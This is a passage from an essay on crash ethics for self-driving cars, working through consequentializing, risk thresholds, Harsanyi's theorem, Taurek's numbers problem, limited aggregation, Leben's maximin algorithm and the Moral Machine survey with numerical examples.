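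The usual solution is to make the ranking relative to the agent. The AV's function subtracts 10 for a killing by the AV and 1 for each death it fails to prevent, so killing the pedestrian lowers the score by 10 and refusing lowers it by 2. The justification is that agents have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But each of the reckless drivers would need a different function, one that gives extra weight to that driver's own killings, and these functions would rank some outcomes in opposite orders. Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that such a theory no longer requires everyone to maximise the good, because there is no single thing for everyone to maximise.

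A manufacturer can probably accept that, since the software in a car only needs a function for that car. But the manufacturer has to decide who the agent is. Suppose the two reckless drivers are also AVs running the same company's software. If the company is the agent, all three possible killings are its own, and the function makes one car kill a pedestrian to prevent the other two cars from each killing one. Treating each car as a separate agent prevents this, but it is an odd way to describe identical copies of one program. Philosophers face the same problem with a person who could break a promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes rankings that are relative to times as well as to agents, which would let today's promise count for more today.

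### Dilemmas and options

Brown proves that a moral theory is equivalent to maximising a single complete ranking of outcomes only if it meets three conditions. First, agents who face the same options must have the same permissible choices. Side constraints violate this condition. Second, at least one option must always be permissible. Third, if one option is permissible and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong option must be wrong whenever both are available.

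The requirement that some option always be permissible conflicts with absolute prohibitions. If killing is always wrong and every path kills someone, then every path is wrong. A utility function can't represent this, because in any finite set of options at least one has the highest utility. Martin Peterson suggests letting the outcomes form a cycle, so that each one ranks below another, but that means giving up transitivity. Dreier answers that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible. Since a car will take some path, a function that picks the least bad one seems more useful than a verdict that they are all wrong. But the function leaves out the idea that hitting the person wronged them, and that the car's manufacturer may owe them something even though no better path existed.

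The last condition rules out some kinds of moral freedom. For example, a planner might be allowed to choose any path at least 80% as good as every alternative. If three paths are worth 100, 80 and 120, only those worth 100 and 120 are permissible. If a path worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the path worth 80 becomes permissible too. No single ranking fits both verdicts, because the path worth 100 is permissible in both cases while the path worth 80 is permissible only in the second.

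The motorcyclist example may involve a similar freedom. Keeling says the AV isn't required to accelerate, which leaves open whether it is permitted to. If both actions are permissible, a single utility function has to give them equal scores. Adding a sixth person to the crowd would then break the tie and make accelerating compulsory, which seems wrong if the AV was free to brake when there were five.

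Some philosophers handle this freedom with two rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a severe headache who can either take their last aspirin or give it to a stranger with a mild one. Taking it leaves less pain overall, while giving it away is better for everyone else. If an action is wrong only when some alternative beats it on both rankings, both choices are permissible. An AV's designer could rank crashes once by deaths and once with a penalty for killing. Accelerating does better on the first ranking and braking on the second, so both are permissible, whether the crowd has five people or six. The designer would still need some way to choose between them, but would no longer have to claim that morality requires the choice.

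### Does this method guide anyone?

In *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), Portmore argues that any plausible moral theory can take this form. Paul Hurley disagrees, arguing that the method fails even for standard theories such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. If Portmore is right, designers might worry that the method is useless because, as Brown puts it, "maximise the good" would mean no more than "an action is right if it is right". Brown's three conditions show that maximising a single ranking does rule out some theories. But a designer could accept this and still object that the numbers in the table only repeat verdicts we already had.

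That complaint is partly correct. The five verdicts show only that the penalty must be above 5 for killing someone as a means and below 5 for killing someone as a side effect. With a crowd of eight, the AV would accelerate if the penalty for killing as a means were 6 and brake if it were 10. The method gives no reason to prefer either number, so the designer has to make another moral judgment.

Once the numbers are fixed, however, the function can guide decisions in cases that nobody used to choose them. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes to find out what a theory of duties implies when information is imperfect. Suppose the AV could nudge the motorcycle instead of ramming it, which would save the crowd but have a 30% chance of killing the rider, and suppose that braking has an 80% chance of leaving all five pedestrians to die. With a penalty of 10 for killing the rider, nudging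 has an expected loss of 3 and braking has an expected loss of 4. The AV should therefore nudge the motorcycle, although it shouldn't ram it when both outcomes are certain. Someone who disagrees must raise the penalty above about 13.3, change another number, or reject the averaging of utilities.

Critics also object that these functions get the explanation backwards. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is a bad outcome, it is bad because breaking the promise was wrong. A function's numbers may therefore match the right verdicts without giving the reasons for them. A car can behave well without those reasons, but its designers will need them when a new type of case arises. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) keeps the reasons explicit by treating duties as conditions that an action must meet to be right, and using observation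 to check whether it meets them.

### How likely must a killing be?

An absolute rule against killing is easy to state when outcomes are certain, but an AV that pulls out of a garage has some chance of killing a pedestrian, as does a person driving a friend to the airport. Huemer considers three versions of such a rule. If it forbids any action with a chance of killing above zero, the AV can never leave the garage. If it applies only when death is certain, it will almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain. The third version sets a threshold, such as forbidding any action with more than a 10% chance of killing an innocent person.

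The most obvious objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a more serious problem, which they illustrate with two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You may kill someone who is trying to murder the group, but never someone who is endangering them by accident. Suppose there is a 6% chance that each skier is innocent, independently of the other, and the threshold is 10%. Each shooting is then permitted on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so shooting both is forbidden.

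One response is to assess each shot separately. But suppose you could hit both skiers with one bullet. That single shot has an 11.6% chance of killing an innocent person, so the rule forbids it, although it allows the same two killings with two bullets. A car company faces a similar problem when it releases software to a fleet. If each trip has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone and the threshold is 1 in a million, every trip is permissible. But a single update that controls 100 trips has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, so it is forbidden.

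Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose applying the threshold to each potential victim separately. Under this rule, you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because neither has more than a 6% chance of being an innocent victim. But the problem returns when several risks fall on the same person, such as someone who crosses the same road every day in front of AVs. Huemer adds that the rule requires imposing many risks just below the threshold rather than one just above it. With a threshold of 1%, a car would have to avoid a manoeuvre that exposed one person to a 1.1% risk, even if the alternative exposed 200 people to a 0.9% risk each. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 dies is about 84%.

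Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives a reason for choosing one threshold over another. Suppose you want to go to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. If you did promise, helping is better than any pleasure and breaking the promise is worse than any boredom. If you didn't, the game is more enjoyable. Once the chance that you promised reaches 50%, helping is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so you have no reason left to go to the game. This makes 50% a principled threshold in the simplest cases, but it would let a car take any risk of killing someone up to 50%, which is far too high.

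A utility function can avoid a sharp threshold by capping the value of the benefits. Suppose that saving lives is never worth more than 100, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An action that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong, but one with up to a 10% risk of doing so is permissible if it saves enough others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way to fit even absolute constraints into ordinary expected utility.

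The skier example shows a problem with this approach. Suppose saving n people is worth 100n / (n + 10), which approaches but never reaches 100, and each skier has a 3% chance of being innocent. Shooting one skier saves ten people, worth 50, at an expected loss of 30. Shooting the other as well adds only about 17, since saving twenty people is worth about 67, but adds another expected loss of 30. Under this function, you should therefore shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people, although you would have shot either one if they had been alone on the mountain. It seems hard to justify to the second group that saving them is worth less because you have already saved the first.

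### Jaywalkers and reckless riders

The skier example assumes that how wrong it is to kill someone depends on whether that person is at fault. Keeling's motorcyclist might have hit a patch of oil or might have been racing, and many people would find it easier to justify hitting a rider who had been racing. The designer can't account for fault by adding a fixed number to the total. Suppose the penalty for killing someone as a means should drop from 10 to 2 if the victim was reckless. If the designer subtracts 8 whenever a victim is at fault, the penalty for letting a reckless person die falls from 1 to −7, so the function counts the death as a benefit. Multiplying both penalties by 0.2 instead gives 2 for killing a reckless person as a means and 0.2 for letting one die. A utility function can still represent the moral view, but it has to let one feature change the weight of another.

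Jaywalkers are a milder case. They have broken a rule, but they mainly endanger themselves, and death is far out of proportion to the offence. Suppose an AV can either brake, with a 0.5 risk of killing a jaywalker, or swerve, with a 0.4 risk of killing someone on the pavement. A planner that gives both people equal weight swerves. To make it brake, the designer has to reduce the jaywalker's weight by more than 20%.

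The car may also be unable to tell who is at fault. A person in the road might be drunk, be a small child, or have fallen off the kerb. If the AV is only 50% sure the person is to blame, the average discount is half as large, so the designer would need a full discount of more than 40% to get the same result. A careful designer might prefer a small discount for fault, or none, because a large one would also apply to some people who did nothing wrong.

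### What a car owes its passengers

Passengers chose to ride, and they benefit from the trip. Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A pedestrian who never uses an AV may also benefit if AVs make the streets safer, but passengers seem to meet Hansson's condition more easily, which is a reason to give them slightly less weight. However, Keeling notes that a manufacturer might have a special obligation to protect its passengers, which is a reason to give them slightly more.

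With the invented risks used earlier, the car in Goodall's bridge case leaves the bridge when everyone counts equally. Giving the occupant 20% less weight because they chose to ride therefore changes nothing, but giving them 15% more because of a special duty changes the manoeuvre. Consent is also a weak argument when the passenger is a child whose parents chose the car.

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura et al., 2020) proposes ethical valence theory as a way to combine such considerations. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each also has a "valence", which depends on how well they fit criteria the designers choose. The valence is mainly meant to reflect what the public will accept. A passenger may have extra weight because they expect the car to act on their behalf, but their safety is never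 the only consideration. In a dilemma, the car acts on the strongest claim.

Suppose that hitting a wall would cause a passenger a harm of 0.3 and that missing the wall would cause a pedestrian a harm of 0.5. The pedestrian has the stronger claim, so the car hits the wall. If the designer multiplies the passenger's claim by a valence of 2, it rises to 0.6, and the car hits the pedestrian instead. (Multiplying is the simplest way to combine the two numbers, but not the only one.)

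Evans and colleagues want the theory to accommodate several moral positions, so they don't specify which features should affect a valence. They allow age, profession and social status in principle, but note that the German ethics code forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age and gender. The theory therefore has the same weakness as consequentializing, because a designer can't use it to work out how much a passenger should count.

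However, Evans and colleagues do take a position on numbers of people. They don't allow the car to add claims together, an approach they borrow from contractualism, which justifies principles by what they mean for each individual. If the risk of death measures the strength of a claim, the occupant in Goodall's bridge example has a claim of 0.9 against the car leaving the bridge, and each person on the bus has a claim of 0.06 against it staying. The car therefore hits the bus head-on, as a maximin planner would, however many people are on board.

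## Adding up harms to different people

Goodall's function and ethical valence theory give different answers about the bridge because only Goodall's function adds up the risks to different people. A utility function can either total everyone's losses or count only the worst-off person's loss. A popular compromise between these two rules can't be represented by any utility function.

### Harsanyi's theorem

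The economist John Harsanyi published the most powerful argument for adding in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out its three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person meets the axioms of expected utility.
- The moral ranking of gambles meets the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" meaning before anyone knows the outcome.

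None of these premises mentions adding. Yet together they imply that the moral ranking must order gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

A crash involving a cyclist and a passenger shows where the sum comes from. We set each person's utility at 0 for dying and 1 for being unhurt, and the moral utility at 0 if both die and 1 if both are unhurt. Suppose one manoeuvre breaks the cyclist's leg, which has utility c for the cyclist, and gives the passenger a concussion, which has utility p for the passenger. We want to find the moral utility of this outcome, x.

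Either of two coin-toss gambles could decide what happens to the cyclist and the passenger. In the shared gamble, if the coin lands heads, the cyclist breaks a leg and the passenger gets a concussion; if it lands tails, both die. In the split gamble, if the coin lands heads, the cyclist breaks a leg and the passenger dies; if it lands tails, the cyclist dies and the passenger gets a concussion. Both gambles give the cyclist an even chance of a broken leg or death, and the passenger an even chance of a concussion or death. They are therefore equally good for each person, and by the Pareto principle they are equally good morally.

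The shared gamble has a moral utility of x/2, because tails scores 0. To score the split gamble, let w be the moral utility when the cyclist is unhurt and the passenger dies, and v the moral utility when the passenger is unhurt and the cyclist dies. For the cyclist, a broken leg is exactly as good as a chance c of being unhurt and otherwise dying. If the passenger dies anyway, the Pareto principle lets us swap one for the other, so a broken leg for the cyclist and death for the passenger has a moral utility of c × w. By the same reasoning, a concussion for the passenger and death for the cyclist has a moral utility of p × v. The split gamble is then worth (cw + pv)/2, and since the two gambles are equally good,

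x = cw + pv

If c is 0.98, p is 0.9 and both weights are 0.5, the outcome has a moral utility of 0.94.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. For example, a planner that counts its passenger one and a half times as much as a cyclist satisfies all three premises. Equal weights require a further premise that people count equally, and some way to compare one person's utility with another's. The philosopher John Broome also describes what he calls the standard objection, that these utilities reflect only which gambles are better for a person and may not measure well-being. This is a serious problem for a proof of utilitarianism, but less serious for a designer who only wants to know whether to add up harms.

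Critics of the premises mostly reject either independence, for reasons like Diamond's coin toss, or the Pareto principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. Of the two coin tosses, the split gamble always leaves one person dead and one alive, while the shared gamble leaves both alive or both dead. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will prefer the shared gamble, and someone who thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one will prefer the split gamble. The Pareto principle rules out both preferences because it depends only on each person's own prospects, which are the same in both gambles. Harsanyi's argument therefore works only if it doesn't matter how people's fates are combined.

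### No one suffers the sum

In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) rejected adding up harms to different people at all. Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek saw no reason to save the five merely because there are more of them, though most people would save them, and thought a coin toss would give everyone an equal chance. None of the six stands to lose more than one life. "Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek wrote, since many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine.

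The political philosopher John Rawls made a related complaint, that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense for a patient to accept a painful operation in return for years of health, because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may get the pain and others the benefit. If a self-driving car hits one pedestrian to spare five others, that pedestrian gets nothing in return. T. M. Scanlon made a similar idea central to contractualism. As Otsuka quotes him, whether a moral principle is justifiable depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it, so several people can't combine their objections into a stronger one.

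In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that there is nothing mysterious about the sum. Someone might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, although they would never feel all fifty at once. Parfit argued that suffering adds up across people just as it does across times. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the sum meaningless, but it doesn't answer Rawls. A person who gets a migraine so that fifty others can avoid headaches is not better off for it, as they would be if the fifty headaches were their own.

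Taurek also argued that David may use the drug to save himself, and that if he may, anyone else may use it to save him. Parfit answered that only David has this permission, because he is the one who would have to give up his life. If Parfit is right, a car's designer can't justify protecting the passenger on the grounds that the passenger would have been allowed to do the same. The designer would need a separate reason, such as a special duty to the customer.

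Taurek's view also conflicts with transitivity. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, describes three strangers, Aaron, Alex and Betty, and a drug that can save either Betty or the other two. If numbers don't count, saving only Aaron is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. But saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving only Aaron, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. Fixed scores can't represent this, because the two ties would require all three options to have the same score.

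Weyma Lübbe tried to restore transitivity by ranking the rescue of Aaron alone below the rescue of Betty, arguing that saving only Aaron lets Alex die for no reason. Muñoz finds the results odd in larger cases. If 100 people each need 1% of the drug and Betty needs all of it, Lübbe's approach makes saving 99 of them worse than saving Betty and letting all 100 die. Muñoz suggests instead that a follower of Taurek could give each option a list of numbers, one for each person, and call an option better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. A planner could use this rule to avoid pointless harm, but not to choose between two paths that endanger different people, which is the choice in a crash dilemma.

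### Saving more people without a sum

Someone can refuse to add up harms to different people and still save five people rather than one. Suppose a self-driving car must hit either one person on the left or one on the right, and it tosses a coin. If there were a second person on the right and the car still tossed a coin, that person could complain that it was acting as if they weren't there. This argument comes from Frances Kamm and Scanlon, and Doggett discusses it in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*. On their view, the claim of one person on the right balances the claim of the person on the left, and the second person's claim then decides in favour of sparing the two. This reasoning doesn't assume that the two people would suffer a larger combined loss.

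The complaint seems fair, but a lottery that gave the pair a two-thirds chance of being saved would also take account of the extra person, without always saving the larger group. Balancing one person's claim against another's also works neatly only when the claims are equal. On Goodall's bridge, the occupant faces a risk of 0.9, while each person on the bus faces 0.06. People in real crashes rarely face identical risks, so a planner could seldom use this method.

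Bradley uses each person's chance of survival to argue for saving the larger group. In Bradley's example, the Joker will randomly divide three hostages into a pair and a single hostage, and Batman must say in advance which group to save. Saving the pair gives each hostage a two-thirds chance of survival, while tossing a coin gives each only a half, so all three should want Batman to save the pair. But the argument works only because the hostages don't yet know which group they will be in, whereas a pedestrian standing alone in front of a car already knows.

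Some people outside philosophy also prefer equal chances. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments on stylised crashes, which found support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances, before the crash, of surviving it. That support persisted when the researchers reworded the problem and offered other lotteries. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, takes a position between saving the greater number and tossing a coin, on which numbers matter but don't always determine whom to save.

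### Adding only comparable harms

Many people accept adding up harms in some cases but not others. They would let one person die to prevent enough cases of paralysis, but not to prevent mild headaches, however many. The usual explanation, which Tomlin (2017) traces to Scanlon and Kamm in *On limited aggregation*, is that a smaller harm counts only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Kamm thinks irrelevant harms shouldn't even break ties. On her view, if a car must kill one of two people, and killing one would also give a bystander a sore throat, the sore throat shouldn't affect the choice.

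*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) developed this into a procedure called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone who stands to lose something has a claim, which is stronger the more they would lose and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

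Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking what a person could permissibly do for themselves. Someone with one dose of medicine may use it to avoid becoming paralysed even if a stranger will die without it, but may not use it to cure their own headache. On this test, paralysis is relevant to death and a headache isn't. Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9% would let enough cases of paralysis, but no number of headaches, outweigh a death. Another 4.1% would let both outweigh it, and 31.2% would let neither. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, so we can infer little about the general public from the survey.

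The trouble starts when harms form a chain. Suppose a company has time to send its fleet only one of three software updates. One would prevent a death, another would prevent 1,000 people from each losing an arm, and the third would prevent a million people from each losing a finger. The numbers come from Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, which uses islands instead of cars. Suppose that losing an arm is relevant to death and losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm, but losing a finger isn't relevant to death. The pairwise judgments are then:

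- Preventing 1,000 lost arms is better than preventing one death.
- Preventing a million lost fingers is better than preventing 1,000 lost arms.
- Preventing one death is better than preventing a million lost fingers.

No utility function fits all three judgments. The first two require the arms update to have a higher number than the death update, and the finger update to have a higher number still. But the last requires the finger update to have a lower number than the death update. Changing the weights can't help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on the numbers.

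Voorhoeve's solution is to let the available options determine which claims are relevant. Suppose a death counts 1, a lost arm 0.01 and a lost finger 0.0001 (invented weights). One death then totals 1, 1,000 lost arms total 10, and a million lost fingers total 100.

| Updates available | Death | Arms | Fingers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or arms | 1 | 10 | – | Arms |
| Arms or fingers | – | 10 | 100 | Fingers |
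| Death or fingers | 1 | – | 0 | Death |
| All three | 1 | 10 | 0 | Arms |

This procedure always produces a choice, but the finger update is worth 100 when nobody's life is at stake and 0 when somebody's is, so each option can no longer have a single fixed score. The procedure also breaks Brown's condition that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, the wrong one stays wrong whenever both are available. When all three updates are available, the company must choose the arms update over the finger update, but when only those two are available, it must choose the finger update.

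Critics find it perplexing that the company would have to find out whether it could prevent the death, although it would never choose to prevent it. Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. Suppose you have a spare room. You are free to live alone rather than take in an asylum seeker, and you would prefer to. Then an acquaintance asks to stay, as you once promised they could. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker. The acquaintance's request can therefore lead you to take in the asylum seeker, even though you never grant the request itself.

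This makes the pattern less strange for people, but it creates a practical problem for a car. A planner can choose only among the paths it generates, and many planners generate only a sample of the possible ones. Adding a path that the planner then rejects could change which of the others it takes. Two cars with the same software and the same view of the road could therefore hit different people because one considered a path that the other missed. A designer could restore a fixed score by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "a million lost fingers when someone's life was at stake" differs from "a million lost fingers", but the score would then depend on a description of all the available options.

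Tomlin finds a further problem when people on the same side face different harms, as they usually do in a crash. Suppose a death counts 9.5, a severe injury 1 and a mild injury 0.11, and that mild injuries are relevant to severe ones but not to death. The car must hit either one person on the left, who would die, or ten people on the right, who would be severely injured. It spares the right, by 10 to 9.5. Now add ten people facing mild injuries to each side, and suppose a harm counts only if it is relevant to the most serious harm on the other side. The mild injuries on the left count, because the most serious harm on the right is a severe injury. Those on the right don't, because the most serious harm on the left is a death. The car now spares the left, by 10.6 to 10, although the same harms were added to both sides.

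We could instead compare every claim with the strongest one on either side. The mild injuries then drop out on both sides, and the car spares the right as before. But suppose 100 people on the left face mild injuries and ten on the right face severe ones, so the car spares the left by 11 to 10. If we add someone facing death to the left, this stronger claim stops the mild injuries from counting, so the left's total falls to 9.5 and the car spares the right.

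Joe Horton argues that limited adding faces a "fatal dilemma" in such cases. As Hart describes it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some versions let a losing group overtake a winning group even when the winning group gains more people with stronger claims. Other versions reverse the result when two losing groups merge and two winning groups merge. Hart denies that the dilemma is fatal, but a designer would still have to choose which of these results to build into the car.

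### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

Leben proposed a rule for cars that doesn't add at all. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, starts from Rawls's "original position", in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rawls thought that they would use maximin to choose the basic rules of society, and Leben applies the same idea to chances of survival in a crash. Danaher (2017), in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars*, breaks the procedure into steps:

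1. Estimate every person's probability of survival under each action.
2. Find the lowest probability for each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If several actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next-lowest ones. If the tie never breaks, choose at random.

In the main example, a car can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car doesn't endanger has a 0.99 chance. The lowest survival probability is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, so the car brakes, even though braking has 3.81 expected deaths and swerving has 1.03. If the pedestrians' chance were 0.01 and the passenger's were 0.05, the car would swerve.

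Keeling objects that the algorithm ignores how many people are in danger. With 400 pedestrians instead of four, it would still brake, because the lowest probability would still be 0.05.

Keeling's other objection is that the algorithm can require large losses for tiny gains, even with only two people. Suppose braking gives a cyclist a 0.10 chance of survival and a passenger 0.99, while swerving gives the cyclist 0.11 and the passenger 0.12. The algorithm would have the car swerve, so the passenger would lose 87 percentage points for the cyclist to gain one. Someone who refuses to add harms can still reject this result. Voorhoeve points out that a claim's strength also depends on how much a person stands to gain or lose, so satisfying the strongest claim isn't the same as helping whoever is worst off. Here the passenger's claim is surely stronger, and a rule that compared claims in pairs would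 have the car brake.

It's also doubtful that people in the original position would choose maximin for crashes. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Since dying is worse than having a bad job, maximin requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

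The same point applies to Leben's example. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a (0.99 + 4 × 0.05)/5, or 24%, chance of survival if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves, so a self-interested person would want it to swerve. Keeling adds that a probability of survival, unlike survival itself, isn't obviously a basic good in Rawls's sense. People in Leben's original position are choosing between gambles on survival, and maximin is hardest to defend when the worst outcome is very unlikely.

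The tie-breaking step turns maximin into leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Leximin can sometimes take account of how many people are at risk. If braking were certain to kill all four pedestrians and swerving were certain to kill only the passenger, the worst-off person would have no chance of survival either way. The second-worst-off would die if the car braked but survive if it swerved, so the car would swerve and save the greater number. But the number of people matters only when the worst-off people's chances are exactly tied. If the passenger and the pedestrians each have a 0.05 chance of survival when the car endangers them, leximin swerves. It brakes if the passenger's chance is 0.049 instead, a difference too small for any crash model to estimate.

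A designer could treat differences smaller than 0.01 as ties, but these ties don't form a consistent ranking. Chances of 0.050 and 0.058 would tie, as would 0.058 and 0.066, but 0.050 and 0.066 would not. Leximin also has no utility function when probabilities can take any value, for the same reason as a ranking that puts the risk of death first and uses damage to break ties. Plain maximin has one, because the lowest survival probability can serve as the score.

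Maximin protects whoever has the worst chance of survival, but like minimising harm, it would give riders little reason to leave their helmets at home. According to Danaher, Leben answers the charge that the algorithm's results are counterintuitive by saying that any moral rule gives such results if a machine follows it consistently. That may be true, but few rules would have a car hit 400 people to raise the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points.

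Engineers can avoid the extreme results by making maximin only one part of the score, as the Munich planner does. Then a large enough difference in average risk can outweigh a small gain for the worst-off person. But this again requires adding up different people's risks, since an average is a total divided by the number of people.

### Risks before the crash or harms after it

Leben's algorithm compares the risks people face before the crash rather than the harms they suffer in it, and this can change which manoeuvre is best. Suppose braking will send a loose wheel into a group of ten pedestrians, killing exactly one, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Swerving endangers only the passenger, who would face a 15% risk of death. Before the crash, the highest risk anyone faces is 10% if the car brakes and 15% if it swerves, so maximin favours braking. But braking is certain to kill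 someone, while swerving has only a 15% chance of doing so. A planner that minimises the expected harm to whoever ends up worst off should therefore swerve.

Limited adding raises the same problem for policies. Suppose a fleet carries a million passengers a year, and its designers must choose between gentle braking, which will kill one passenger and hurt nobody else, and firm braking, which will kill nobody but give everyone a mild headache. Before the year begins, each passenger faces either a one-in-a-million risk of death or a certain headache, and many would sensibly prefer the risk. But judged by the harms that follow, the choice is between one death and a million headaches, and a supporter of limited adding must prevent the death. Kowalczyk describes a shipwreck with the same structure.

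Someone who adds up expected harms doesn't face this conflict. If a headache is h times as bad as a death, the total harm is 1,000,000 × h from firm braking and 1 from gentle braking. Beforehand, each passenger's expected harm is h from firm braking and one millionth from gentle braking. These are the totals divided by a million, so the two comparisons always agree. This is a considerable advantage of adding, and anyone who rejects adding has to say which perspective counts.

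Supporters of limited adding could reply that people needn't accept even a tiny risk of death to avoid a headache. Kowalczyk's own puzzle doesn't depend on their attitude to risk. A captain has medicine for one of three islands. Without it, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. In thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is between two of the islands and that three positions are equally likely:

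| Nearer island | Further island | Limited adding favours |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | C | C |
| C | A | A |

Under limited adding, the captain should sail to the further island, whichever position is the true one. But each island is the nearer one in one position and the further one in another, so every islander has the same one-third chance of rescue if the captain always sails to the nearer island instead, with a shorter and less stressful wait. Always sailing to the further island is therefore worse for everyone. A supporter of limited adding can avoid this result by applying the relevance test to people's risks instead of their eventual harms, but must then reject a decision that would be right in every possible position.

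The choice also depends on how long before the crash we measure the risks. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people on Goodall's bridge would want the AV to drive off it, because their risk of death would be about 8.2%, compared with 9.1% in the head-on collision. Once they are sitting in the AV and the bus is in their lane, those risks become 90% and 40%, and they would want the car to stay on the bridge. A designer who writes the software months in advance can reasonably use the earlier risks, since nobody yet knows who will be in which vehicle. But someone who always takes the bus and someone who always rides in the AV face different risks from the start, so there may be no policy that is best for both.

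## Learning the weights from people's choices

Most of the weights in the examples so far are invented, because no theory supplies them. Geisslinger and colleagues left theirs to social consensus, and Evans and colleagues tied a road user's valence to what the public will accept. Both approaches require measuring what the public thinks. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, the online survey about crash dilemmas, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

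### What the survey asked

In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it can either stay in its lane and kill one group of up to five characters or swerve and kill another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. They can't toss a coin or answer that the two outcomes are equally bad, a restriction that the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later challenged. The twenty possible characters include a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, doctors, executives, a dog and a cat.

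Each session has one completely random dilemma and twelve that test six features, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. An age dilemma, for example, puts younger characters in one group and the same number of older ones in the other. The software also varies three other features at random: which group dies if the car stays in its lane, whether a group is inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine features allow about 26 million different dilemmas. Because the software assigns features at random, children in the survey are no more likely than adults to be crossing legally, so legality can't explain a preference for saving children.

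Awad and colleagues measured each feature's influence by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that people spare a group when that feature changes. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which is the share of younger groups that people spared minus the share of older groups they spared. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the two shares add up to 1. People therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

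The same conversion works for the other features. The table uses the exact figures from Awad and colleagues for age and for staying in the lane. The other human figures come from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), which gives them to one decimal place.

| Preference | AMCE | Share of choices that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% |
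| More characters over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | 80–85% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3–0.4 | 65–70% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.3 | 65% |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | 60% |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 55% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% |
| Staying over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The strongest preferences are for sparing humans, more lives and the young. The preference for staying in the lane is weak, but we can learn little from it about how people see killing and letting die, since the car kills someone either way.

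### Average effects aren't weights

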